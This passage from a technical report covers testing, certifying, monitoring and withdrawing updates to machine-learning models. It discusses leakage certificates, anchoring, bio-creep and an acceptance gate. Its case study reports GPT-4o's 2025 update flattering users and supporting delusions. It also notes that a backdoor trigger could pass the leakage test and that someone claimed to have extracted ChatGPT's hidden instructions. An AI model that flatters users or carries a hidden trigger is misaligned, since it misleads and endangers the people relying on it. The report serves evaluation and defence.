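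4. Among the inputs outside the declared scope, it counts how many get a different decision. Their share is the leakage.

The total share of decisions that change is then

total change = m × in-scope change + (1 − m) × leakage

Here m is the share of all inputs that fall inside the declared scope. For the medical update of Qwen, medical questions made up 18.4% of the test questions. The model changed 22.1% of its answers to them and 9.9% of its answers to the rest, so

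total change = 0.184 × 0.221 + 0.816 × 0.099 = 0.041 + 0.081 = 0.122

or about 12%. Only a third of the changed answers were to medical questions.

The formula also shows why a limit on total change doesn't work. If the developer allowed a total change of 2%, the update would fail even with no leakage, because the intended changes alone come to 4.1%. With a limit high enough to allow them, the test would reveal little about what happened to the other questions.

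Without the hash, a developer could define the scope after training to include whatever changed, and then report no leakage. A developer could also declare a scope so wide that nothing lies outside it, so anyone who reports leakage should also report m.

A developer can measure leakage without knowing the right answers, because it only compares the two versions with each other. The comparison would suit a hiring system that makes yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the vendor updates its model to recognise a new diploma in retail, which 5% of 20,000 applicants hold, and declares those applicants as the scope of the update. The vendor runs both versions on stored applications from the other 19,000. If leakage is 3%, 570 of them get a different decision for no declared reason. The vendor should compare the decisions at a fixed cut-off score. If the shortlist instead has a fixed number of places, every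 diploma holder who gains a place takes it from somebody else, and that change would count as leakage.

Leakage is of little use for the retailer's routine retraining on the past year's applications. That update may change any applicant's ranking, so the declared scope would cover everyone. The vendor has to rely instead on tests such as comparing shortlisting rates.

The same comparison works for a retrieval store. An administrator who adds a new returns policy can declare its scope as questions about returns, ask the system a set of questions outside that scope before and after adding the policy, and count the answers that change.

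### Where the changes appear

In another experiment, Usama and Qadir trained models to follow a new rule that files science and technology news articles under "Business". The Qwen model learned the rule well, and the share of these articles that it filed under "Business" rose by 83 percentage points. But leakage was 21.8%, and accuracy outside news fell by 10.5 points.

The cause was a pattern across the training data. Every question listed the topics in the same order, with "Business" as option C and "Science/Technology" as option D. The models had partly learned to prefer C to D, whatever the question was about, and more than 80% of the changed answers outside news moved to C. A reviewer who checked each training item would have found that it followed the new rule. When the researchers shuffled the order of the options, the Qwen model still learned the rule, and leakage fell to 7.9%.

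They also tested whether a developer could predict which answers outside the scope would change. They had a language model judge how closely each question matched a written description of the update, and separately measured how similar the question was to the training data. The AUC of these predictions ranged from 0.42 to 0.58, little better than guessing. Even someone who re-checked the medical batch carefully would therefore have no good way to tell which legal or scientific answers were at risk.

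The old model's uncertainty was a much better guide to which answers would change in the medical and legal updates, with an AUC between 0.86 and 0.91. An answer that the old model barely preferred to the alternative is easy to change. Uncertainty was less useful for the news rule, with an AUC of 0.64, because that update also changed confident answers. Running a quarter of the planned training as a trial and seeing which answers changed gave an AUC of at least 0.85 in seven of eight cases, but this requires the developer to test a model again.

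### Keeping the new model close to the old one

The researchers trained 256 variants of their updates and found that leakage closely followed one measure, the KL divergence between the old and new models on questions outside the scope. For a single question it is

KL = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the old model gives to answer i, qᵢ is the probability the new model gives to it, and the sum runs over all the answers. The rank correlation between average KL and leakage was 0.94.

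An answer can change only if the KL for that question is at least g²/2, where g is the gap between the old model's two highest probabilities. Suppose the old model gave answer A 70% and answer B 30%, and the new model gives them 60% and 40%. The gap was 0.4, so the answer could change only if the KL were at least 0.08. The KL is about 0.022, and the model still chooses A. If the old model had been split 52% to 48%, a KL of 0.0008 could have been enough to change the answer.

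Usama and Qadir therefore add the divergence to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

training loss = loss on the new task + β × average KL on other questions

The number β sets how much weight the old answers get. The other questions don't need correct answers, because the old model supplies the target. The researchers call this anchoring, and it builds on methods others had used to keep models from changing more than necessary. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with anchoring at β = 10. The gain is measured in percentage points. For the medical update, it is the rise in accuracy, and for the news rule, it is the rise in the share of science and technology articles filed under "Business".

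| Update and model | Ordinary: gain | Ordinary: leakage | Anchored: gain | Anchored: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Qwen 7B | 2.2 | 9.9% | 2.0 | 1.4% |
| Medical, Llama 8B | 1.3 | 15.9% | 2.0 | 2.5% |
| News rule, Qwen 7B | 82.7 | 21.8% | 82.3 | 1.1% |
| News rule, Llama 8B | 83.1 | 30.5% | 83.5 | 2.0% |

On a larger set of medical questions, ordinary training improved Qwen by 2.8 points and anchored training improved it by 1.5 to 2.2, so anchoring reduced an already small gain.

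Other remedies did worse. Gentler training of the Qwen medical update never brought leakage below 4.2%, and at that setting the medical gain was only 0.6 points. Holding the model to its old replies on general chat text barely helped, because the anchoring questions have to be in the same format as the ones the developer wants to protect. Anchoring also fell short on a third model, Mistral 7B. Using a larger model didn't solve the problem by itself either, since a Qwen model with 72 billion weights still leaked about 7% after ordinary medical training.

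A developer could instead send only questions inside the scope to the new model and keep the old one for everything else, which makes leakage zero by design. But the language model that sorted the questions recognised only 63% to 77% of those inside the scope, and the developer would have lost 10% to 25% of the intended change.

### How many questions a certificate takes

A certificate here states that leakage is no more than a stated tolerance. The procedure must issue it wrongly at most 5% of the time. At a tolerance of 2%, this requires 149 random questions outside the scope with no changed answers, or about 150 by the rule of three.

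That number is valid only if the developer chooses it in advance and checks the result only once. In practice, developers check results as they arrive and stop testing when the results look good. Usama and Qadir simulated a developer who recalculates an ordinary statistical limit after every five questions. The procedure certified 33% of updates that leaked exactly 2%, more than six times the permitted rate of error.

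They use two tests that remain valid however often the developer looks. If the developer declares the 2% tolerance beforehand, an update with no changed answers passes after 172 questions. The other test leaves the tolerance open. When none of n answers has changed, it certifies any tolerance ε for which

(n + 1) × (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

and at 2% this takes 451 questions. An update that leaks a little needs more. With true leakage of 1%, the typical number was 1,070 for the test with a declared tolerance and 2,340 for the other.

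No ordinary update to the two main models using LoRA, the small add-on method, received a certificate, even at 5%. With anchoring, the medical, legal and news updates to both models all received one after 200 to 1,750 questions. The certificates still held when the researchers retrained the anchored models from new random starting points and tested them on about 12,000 reserved questions that no model had seen during development.

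Certificates much below 1% aren't possible for now, because a model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question. Computers process requests in groups, and the grouping slightly changes how numbers inside the model are rounded. Rerunning the unchanged Qwen model with the requests grouped differently changed 0.7% of its answers.

### Conversations, subgroups and harm

That instability grows with the length of the answer, because once a single word differs, the rest of the reply can change too. Usama and Qadir gave the models 2,000 prompts from real conversations, allowed replies of up to 256 tokens, and asked a larger Qwen model whether the old and new replies had the same substance. Regrouping the requests, with no update to the models, changed the substance of 21.4% of the tested Qwen model's replies and 11.4% of Llama's. Ordinary updates changed between 40% and 51% of replies,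 and anchored updates changed 23% to 40%. No anchored update could earn a certificate at 5% or even 10%.

The judge's mistakes may explain some of these changes, since nobody compared its verdicts with people's. Even so, a company that fine-tunes a chatbot can't yet use this method to show that an update stayed within its scope. It could use the method to certify narrower decisions, such as whether the chatbot refuses a request or which department it sends a customer to.

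A low average over all questions can also hide a large change in a small group of them. In one experiment, researchers used anchoring to teach models 400 false facts. Overall leakage in Qwen was only 5.3%, but the model changed its answers to about nine in ten closely related questions about other subjects. In the hiring example, leakage of 2% could mean that the update changed the decision for every applicant over 60. If a group matters, the developer has to test it separately, with enough cases from that group.

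A low leakage figure also doesn't show whether the changes are good or bad. A corrected mistake outside the scope counts the same as a new one. Changes inside the scope don't count at all, so a medical update that made the model recommend dangerous doses could still receive a perfect certificate. In three of their own tests on fresh questions, the researchers could not confirm that the update had improved the model's medical answers, but it still received a certificate.

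The paper is a recent preprint, and its evidence comes mostly from public exam questions and classification tasks in a single format. The finding that the effects of narrow updates spread is convincing because it appeared in several model families and under several training methods. It is less certain that the certificates would hold on a company's real inputs, which change over time.

### A guarantee that holds for any data

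*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to set limits on a model's weights before the new data exists. The method calculates a region around the current weights in which every setting meets a chosen requirement, such as an error rate of at most 10% on the original task. The developer can then train on any data with any method. If the new weights fall outside the region, software moves them to a point inside it.

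Written as a formula, the region T must satisfy

average of φ(θ′, x, y) ≤ δ for every θ′ in T

where θ′ is a possible setting of the weights, x is an input from the original task, y is its right answer, φ scores how badly the model does on it, and δ is the limit.

Suppose a model has two weights, currently 2.0 and −1.0, and the calculation shows that the requirement holds whenever the first is between 1.8 and 2.3 and the second is between −1.2 and −0.9. If training moves the weights to 2.6 and −1.1, the software lowers the first to 2.3 and leaves the second unchanged.

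Testing the updated model provides a guarantee that item-level checks do not, because it covers the model that results from any batch, including one altered to cause harm. For example, a hiring vendor could in principle require the model to shortlist at least 25% of one group and at most 31% of the other. No batch, however biased, could then push the ratio of the two rates below 80% on applicants like those in the vendor's sample.

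The guarantee holds only if the approved model already meets the requirement and the developer can express that requirement as a score. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used the error rate on the earlier task in their experiments. Like any average, an error rate can stay the same while individual answers change. The medical update of Qwen, for example, would have met a requirement to maintain accuracy outside medicine, although it changed a tenth of the answers.

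The developer measures the score on a sample, so the guarantee holds only with a certain probability and needs a safety margin. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula for such margins, gives about 4 percentage points at 95% confidence for 1,000 test cases and about 1.2 for 10,000. The guarantee also holds only for inputs like those in the sample. If a hospital begins to treat a new group of patients, the old calculation doesn't cover them.

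The region may also be too small for the model to learn anything useful. For example, a region that contains only the current weights is safe but allows no updates. The largest safe region is too hard to compute, so the researchers look for simple shapes, such as boxes, and accept a good region that may not be the largest.

They tested the method on handwritten digits, small photographs, hate speech detection and adapting a model to more languages. They report that it caused no more forgetting than the usual methods, which offer no guarantee. These are narrow tasks with clear measures of success, and a guarantee for a chatbot's general behaviour is still far off.

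### What the tests cost

Data checks take little compute partly because they don't require training a model. If a batch is going to fail, it is better to find out before training on it. For small updates, though, skipping the training saves only a modest amount of time. Usama and Qadir trained all the weights of a model with 7 or 8 billion weights in under three minutes on a single high-end graphics processor. Anchoring with 64 of the other questions at each training step took 21 to 23 minutes, about nine times as long.

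The leakage test itself needs a few hundred to a few thousand questions. A computer runs them through both versions, and no expert has to supply the answers. The data check can take more human work. In the earlier example, a person needed about 16 hours to review the applications that a classifier had flagged for health information. So for a system that makes simple decisions, saving work is a poor reason to check only the data.

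Tests that need correct answers are more expensive. If an expert takes two minutes to judge each case, 1,000 test cases take 33 hours, although a developer can reuse some of them for later updates, within limits. The FDA's plans require this kind of test for medical devices. A broad safety evaluation of a general-purpose chatbot costs even more, as Anthropic's 2,600 simulated investigations of each new model suggest. Developers of such models have the strongest financial reason to rely on data checks, even though data checks work least well on their models.

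Data checks are still necessary when the updated model is tested. A failed test rarely shows which items to remove, and a developer with records of where its data came from can find the cause much faster. Some rules also apply to the data regardless of how the model behaves. If applicants haven't consented to the use of their records, training on them may be unlawful even if the model never reproduces any of their contents.

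A test of the model can also miss a fault that appears only on rare inputs. A sample of ordinary questions would almost never contain a trigger phrase like the one Souly and colleagues planted, so a model poisoned that way could pass the leakage test.

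## Repeated updates, monitoring and withdrawal

A developer that tests every update still has to decide how much decline in safety to tolerate each time. Each update in a series can stay within that tolerance while their combined effect leaves the system far below the standard that evaluators approved. Whether anyone notices depends on which older version the developer compares each update with.

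### Which version to compare with

Suppose evaluators approved the hiring system when it ranked 90% of test candidates correctly, and the rules allow a loss of up to 1 percentage point. Each of the next ten updates lowers that score by 1 point. If the developer compares each version with its predecessor, all ten pass and the system ends at 80%. If the developer compares each version with the approved baseline, the first update passes at 89% and the second fails at 88%.

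Comparing only with the baseline has the opposite weakness, because it ignores later gains. If several updates had raised the score from 90% to 96%, a new version at 89% would still pass, despite scoring 7 points lower than the version it would replace.

The FDA expects device manufacturers to compare a retrained model with both the original device and the latest version. These comparisons catch both of these failures but can miss a slow decline from a peak. Suppose the tolerance is 5 points, the original scored 80%, the third version 88% and the fourth 84%. A fifth version at 80% passes both comparisons because it equals the original and is 4 points below the fourth, but it is 8 points worse than the third.

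### Bio-creep

Statisticians knew this problem from drug trials. A company can win approval for a new drug by showing that it is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug only has to come within a margin of the last one, the drugs can get steadily worse. T. R. Fleming discussed this decline as bio-creep in 2008.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied whether the same thing would happen to medical software that a manufacturer updates under a plan approved in advance. They simulated diagnostic models and measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients a model detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly identifies as healthy. They counted a new model as acceptable if it was better on one measure and at most 5 percentage points worse on the other.

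In one simulation, every proposed model was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from step to step. Each step met the rule, but after two steps both measures had dropped by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposed models improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the sensitivity of the last approved model, averaged over 50 runs.

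| Policy | Steady decline | Alternating decline and improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original only | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing a new model with the last version failed in the first simulation, and comparing it with the original did poorly in the second. Only the policy in the last row did well in both. It tests a new model against the oldest approved version first, works forward to the newest, and stops at the first failure.

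That policy also has an error budget. Each test carries a small risk of approving a bad model, and the risks add up over many tests. The policy therefore makes each new test strict enough to keep the expected number of bad approvals in a moving window of about 15 rounds at or below 0.2. A more generous variant gives manufacturers extra budget when a version proves better than the previous best. Approval alone doesn't earn extra budget, because a manufacturer could then build it up by switching back and forth between two equally good models.

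This protection slows down good updates. When every proposed model was 4 points better than the current one, all the policies that allowed updates ended near 80% sensitivity, but average sensitivity over the whole period was 75.3% with the strict policy and 77.1% when the developer compared only with the last version. Feng and colleagues concede that their policies can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that experts do a full analysis every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

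The more serious limitation is that the policies depend on fairly stable conditions. In a further simulation, the ranking of the models changed over time, so a worse model sometimes looked better. The strict policy ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this problem. Earlier protections control the error rate only if the data distribution stays the same, which a hiring vendor can't assume if its applicants change every year.

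### Adding up leakage

Small changes to individual decisions can accumulate even if accuracy stays the same. Usama and Qadir, who measure leakage as the share of decisions that an update changes outside its declared scope, derived a limit for a whole series:

share changed outside all declared scopes ≤ ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_T

Here T is the number of updates, and each ℓ is the share of all inputs that lie outside one update's scope and whose decisions that update changed. The result holds because, if the first and last versions decide an input differently, at least one update must have changed the decision. If the input lies outside every declared scope, that change counted as leakage for that update.

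Ten updates with 2% leakage each can therefore change up to 20% of decisions that no update was meant to affect. The limit reaches 100%, and so no longer rules out any amount of change, after fifty such updates or after twenty with 5% leakage each.

Actual drift is usually smaller, because updates often change the same uncertain decisions and sometimes reverse one another's changes. Usama and Qadir applied four updates in a row: medical questions, legal questions, the news rule and a set of edited facts. After ordinary fine-tuning, 19.0% of the Qwen model's decisions outside all four scopes had changed, as had 41.1% of Llama's. With anchoring, which trains the new model to stay close to the old one on other questions, the figures were 4.3% and 5.8%.

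The certified limits of the anchored updates added up to 12.0% for Qwen and 17.6% for Llama, about three times the true drift. Comparing the final model directly with the original gave much tighter limits of 5.2% and 6.8%. A developer that has kept the approved baseline should therefore compare the newest version directly with it rather than rely on the sum.

The limit also covers less with every update, because it excludes all the scopes declared so far. If a developer declares a different tenth of the inputs each time, the limit covers no inputs after ten updates. Large changes could then happen anywhere without breaking any certificate.

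### Why an old test set gets easier

A test set gives a fair result for a model developed without it. But developers usually test several candidates on the same set, keep the best one and build the next version from it. Suppose a vendor tests 20 new versions that all have the same true accuracy as the current one, 90%. On 1,000 test cases, chance alone moves a score by about 1 point. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will on average score about 1.8 points too high, and the vendor would announce this as an improvement.

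With further rounds of testing, the vendor also learns what scores well on this test, even if nobody trains on the test cases. The system can then reach a fixed pass mark with less and less real quality.

The simplest remedy is to test on new data. Feng and colleagues assume that the manufacturer tests each model on cases that arrive after it proposes the model. New cases also reflect current patients or applicants, but someone has to label them with the correct answers, a step that leakage tests avoid.

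A developer that can't get fresh cases can make the test stricter. Even with fresh cases, if ten certificates each have a 5% risk of error and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is up to 40%. Usama and Qadir therefore divide the 5% over the whole series, allowing a risk of about 3% for the first update, 0.8% for the second and 0.03% for the tenth. If the developer uses the same test set to choose among candidates, the allowed risks must be far lower, because the 5% must also be divided among all possible sequences of choices. With four candidates per update, the allowed risk for the fifth update is about one in 840,000.

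This requires fewer extra questions than one might expect. With a single planned test and no changed answers, certifying 2% leakage at that level takes about 680 questions instead of 149, though an update that leaks a little needs many more.

Limiting feedback also helps, because a developer can learn much more about the test from detailed scores than from pass-or-fail results. Whoever holds the test set can report only "pass" or "fail", or release a new score only when it beats the old record by a set amount. Ten pass-or-fail results can come out in only 1,024 ways, so a statistician can set a threshold that allows for all of them.

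### The BRIDGE acceptance gate

Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, a preprint from October, proposes a way to reuse labelled data without letting the same cases both choose an update and judge it. The target is the "false improvement", an accepted update that proves no better than the current model on separate data. The gate works as follows:

1. The program divides 1,800 labelled cases into three parts of 600.
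2. It picks the best candidate using two parts and compares it with the current model on the third. It does this three times, so every part serves once as the judge.
3. It pools the results and draws 20,000 random resamples to estimate how much the gain could vary by chance.
4. It accepts the update only if the gain exceeds 0.5 points in at least about 95% of the resamples.
5. After acceptance, it chooses the final candidate again using all 1,800 cases.

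Sunaryono compared the BRIDGE gate with the naive rule of accepting any update that scores higher on the validation data. Across five collections of datasets, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the updates that the naive rule accepted were false improvements. With BRIDGE, the figure was at most 1.7%. Under the naive rule, false improvements were most common among small gains, making up 38% to 64% of accepted updates that gained 0.5 points or less.

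One collection consisted of 12 clinical tasks built from existing records, including mammography screening, intensive care and health surveys. Sunaryono repeated the procedure 200 times on each and scored the models by net benefit:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of sick patients the model flags, FP the number of healthy patients it flags, and n the total number of patients. The threshold p is the risk at which a doctor would act. At p = 0.2, finding one sick patient offsets four false alarms. By this measure, 20.0% of the updates that the naive rule accepted were false improvements, compared with none of the 1,199 that BRIDGE accepted.

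The clinical result is weaker than these figures suggest. The 12 tasks come from only six sources, and all the naive rule's false improvements were in two of them, both American health surveys. Across the six sources, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.17). This was also a second attempt, as an earlier run used a different measure and failed one of its criteria. When Sunaryono scored the same tasks by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, the naive rule was wrong only 0.3% of the time and BRIDGE 0.4%.

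An accepted update can also score as an improvement but create more follow-up work than a hospital could handle. Per 1,000 patients, the accepted updates found 91 more sick people and raised 197 more false alarms. By the formula, this is a net gain of about 42 sick patients found, but the hospital would have to follow up 386 patients instead of 98. Part of the gain came from moving a cut-off that nobody had set for this purpose.

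A plain holdout, which reserves a third of the labelled cases to judge the chosen update, avoided false improvements about as well as BRIDGE. It also accepted no false improvements in the clinical tasks, but it approved 41 updates per 100 decisions, compared with 50 for BRIDGE. Sunaryono also tested each part of the gate by adding it alone to the naive rule. Using the resamples to allow for chance reduced false improvements the most in four of the five collections, and tied with requiring a minimum gain on the clinical tasks. The evidence is indirect for added data, because the main tests covered new cut-offs and new mixtures of models, not retraining on new records.

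### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

A 2025 update to ChatGPT shows that a fault can get past a large developer's tests. On 25 April, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this behaviour posed risks to mental health.

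The model had a track record by then. The software developer Willison (2025) notes that the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch. He quotes a statement in which OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. If that feedback included ratings, checking each one would not have helped, because a user who approves of a flattering answer has given a genuine rating. The harm comes from training on many such ratings.

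ChatGPT's hidden standing instructions may have contributed too. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted them before and after the withdrawal and found differences that could explain some of the flattery.

OpenAI already had a written rule against this behaviour. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune that its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has a section on sycophancy. But a written rule protects users only if the company tests for the behaviour and stops the release when a model fails.

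OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after releasing it, and put users back on an earlier version. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that this followed widespread complaints, including examples of the model supporting delusions. Three days is fast for a software company, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so many people could have used the update before the withdrawal began.

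OpenAI promised to change its training methods and standing instructions. It also said it would let more users test and comment on updates before release and would extend its evaluations to problems beyond sycophancy, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. The most important change for approval is OpenAI's pledge to treat sycophancy as a reason to block a launch, according to a summary by the Marketing AI Institute. Avoiding sycophancy was previously a stated goal and would now be a pass-or-fail criterion, but this criterion covers only a fault the company now knows about.

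### What monitoring can detect, and how fast

Monitoring after release covers inputs, decisions, outcomes and complaints. A developer can track inputs and decisions from the first day, because doing so doesn't require knowing the right answers. How quickly it detects a change depends on the size of the change and the amount of traffic.

After the retraining, the hiring system shortlisted 30% of one group and 23% of the other. A test with a 5% false alarm rate needs about 490 applications from each group for an 80% chance of detecting that gap. At 20,000 applications a year, collecting them takes about two and a half weeks. Detecting a gap between 30% and 28% would take about 33 weeks. If the retailer repeats the test every week, it needs a stricter threshold, or the test will eventually raise a false alarm by chance.

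A test on stored applications would have found the larger gap before release, so monitoring is more useful for changes that stored data can't show, such as a new kind of applicant or a fault in another system.

Rare harms take longer to find. If an update harms one case in 10,000, a monitor has to examine about 30,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them. A popular chatbot handles that many conversations quickly, but a hospital with 50 patients a day needs 600 days. Somebody also has to recognise the harm, and users may not complain about a chatbot that flatters them if they enjoy it.

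Outcomes can arrive too late to be much use. Feng and colleagues give the example of a blood test for early cancer, which its developer checks against doctors' diagnoses over the following 30 months. A hospital that installs a new version every year would install two newer versions before the first complete results came in. Some outcomes never become known, because the test result affects what patients and doctors do next. Similarly, the retailer never learns how well the applicants it rejected would have worked.

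### What to keep for a withdrawal

A developer can restore an earlier version only if it has kept everything that determined the system's behaviour. For the hiring system, this includes:

- the weights, the software that runs them and the code that prepares each application
- the standing instructions, cut-off scores and other settings
- a dated copy of the retrieval store, if there is one
- the test results and the signed list of training data for that version.

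Restoring only the weights might not fix the fault, for example if a changed instruction caused it. In the hospital with four connected systems, withdrawing an update to System A would also change the scores that reach Systems B and C. If the vendors of B and C had adjusted their products to the new scores, the hospital would have to restore those settings too.

The old version also needs regular tests on current cases. Years after approval, it may perform worse than the faulty update because patients or applicants have changed, and a developer that discovers this only during an emergency will have no safe version to restore.

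The developer of an open model can't withdraw an update from people who have already downloaded it, a point that the Marketing AI Institute's article makes about the GPT-4o case. A customer who fine-tunes a supplier's model can restore an old version only while the supplier keeps the underlying model running.

Withdrawal doesn't reverse the decisions a faulty version has already made. The retailer needs a log that shows which version ranked which applicant, so that it can run the affected applications through the restored version and contact people it wrongly rejected. It should also mark all records from the period when the faulty version was in use, to keep that version's rejections out of the next training batch.
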